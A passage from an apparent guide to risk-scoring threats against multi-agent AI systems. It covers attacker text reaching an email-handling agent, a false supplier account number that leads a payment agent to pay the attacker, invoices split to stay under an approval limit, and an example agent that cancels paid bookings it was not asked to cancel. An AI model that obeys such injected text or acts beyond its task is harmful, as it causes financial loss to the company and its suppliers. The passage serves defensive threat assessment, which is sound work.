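The successful limits reduce what the agent can do after it goes wrong. None of the limits makes it less likely to go wrong, because customer emails are a normal part of its work and an attacker can always send it text. The sandbox doesn't lower the score, because MATRA counts the easiest remaining route and the agent can still send email.

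A limit can also remove a useful function. In the example of corrupted bookings, the developer asks the agent to cancel old unpaid bookings, and it cancels paid ones too. With read-only access, the agent couldn't cancel any. Van hamme and colleagues' other suggestion, having a person confirm changes before they take effect, keeps the function but takes someone's time.

#### Ranking the supplier threats

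Candidate (a) has a high impact. The attacker has to get a false account number into the record and then get C to pay that account. Both objectives are easy, so the risk is 9. If the company held every payment to a changed account until someone phoned the supplier on a known number, the second objective would become difficult and the risk would fall to 3.

The ranking of (d) depends on the result of its test. The impact is moderate, because the company may recover the money. If C pays the three invoices separately, the likelihood is high and the risk is 6. If C combines them and the officer sees a €12,000 payment, the likelihood is low and the risk is 2.

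#### Where the scores can mislead

The likelihoods in the case study are expert judgements, and their coarse scale makes them hard to mistake for measurements. Van hamme and colleagues suggest using attack tests to improve these judgements. The most relevant data would be attack success rates from the company's own system.

Considering only the easiest route can make the risk look too low. If an attacker has three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Van hamme and colleagues therefore also examine all the open routes together. Considering only the hardest objective can make the risk look too high, because an attacker who must achieve two objectives, each with a 50% chance of success, may achieve both only 25% of the time.

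MATRA's case study has a single agent, and Van hamme and colleagues say the method may need to be extended to follow an attack from one agent to another. A team can partly make up for this by treating each handoff as an objective. For (a), A must pass on the request, B must accept it, and C must pay.

### What to record and when to reopen the list

For each threat, the team should keep:

- the threat statement, including the attacker's starting access
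- the level of evidence, with a link to the test results or incident report
- the number of runs and successes, and what counted as a success
- the likelihood and what it is based on
- the planned response, the person responsible and the date
- the changes that would reopen the question

Yang and colleagues recommend also recording the exact model, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the program or model that checked the result for every test run. For the supplier system, the state would include the prompts, each agent's permissions and the contents of the supplier record. Without these details, testers who get a different result next year can't tell whether the defence improved or the test changed.

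Ghosh and colleagues warn that a new model, tool or piece of code can make an assessment out of date soon after the team finishes it. Some changes should therefore reopen the list automatically.

| Change | Example in the supplier system | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | Agent A can now send email | Every route that could end in a leak or a false message |
| New model | C runs on a cheaper model | All tests that depend on what C decides |
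| New memory store | The agents can search old invoices | Threats that reviewers rejected because no such store existed |
| New agent or connection | A fourth agent checks invoices | Every route through the new agent, and who trusts its verdict |
| New rule or limit | The approval limit rises to €10,000 | The impact of every threat that stays below the limit |

The effect of an architectural change on safety is hard to guess. In Hagag and colleagues' comparison of architectures, giving GPT-4o agents a shared memory increased harmful code-writing from 18% to 24% when a coordinator ran the team, but reduced it from 21% to 15% when the agents talked to one another directly. Connecting the agents in a chain was safer than using a coordinator when the agents did browser tasks, but much riskier when they wrote code.

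When the system changes, a team that has recorded which components each threat passes through can rerun only the tests for the affected threats and have the model list new candidates for the part that changed. The team should also reopen the list after an incident, or when researchers publish a new kind of attack. An attack tree lets the analyst add the new technique under the objective it serves and see which outcomes become more likely.
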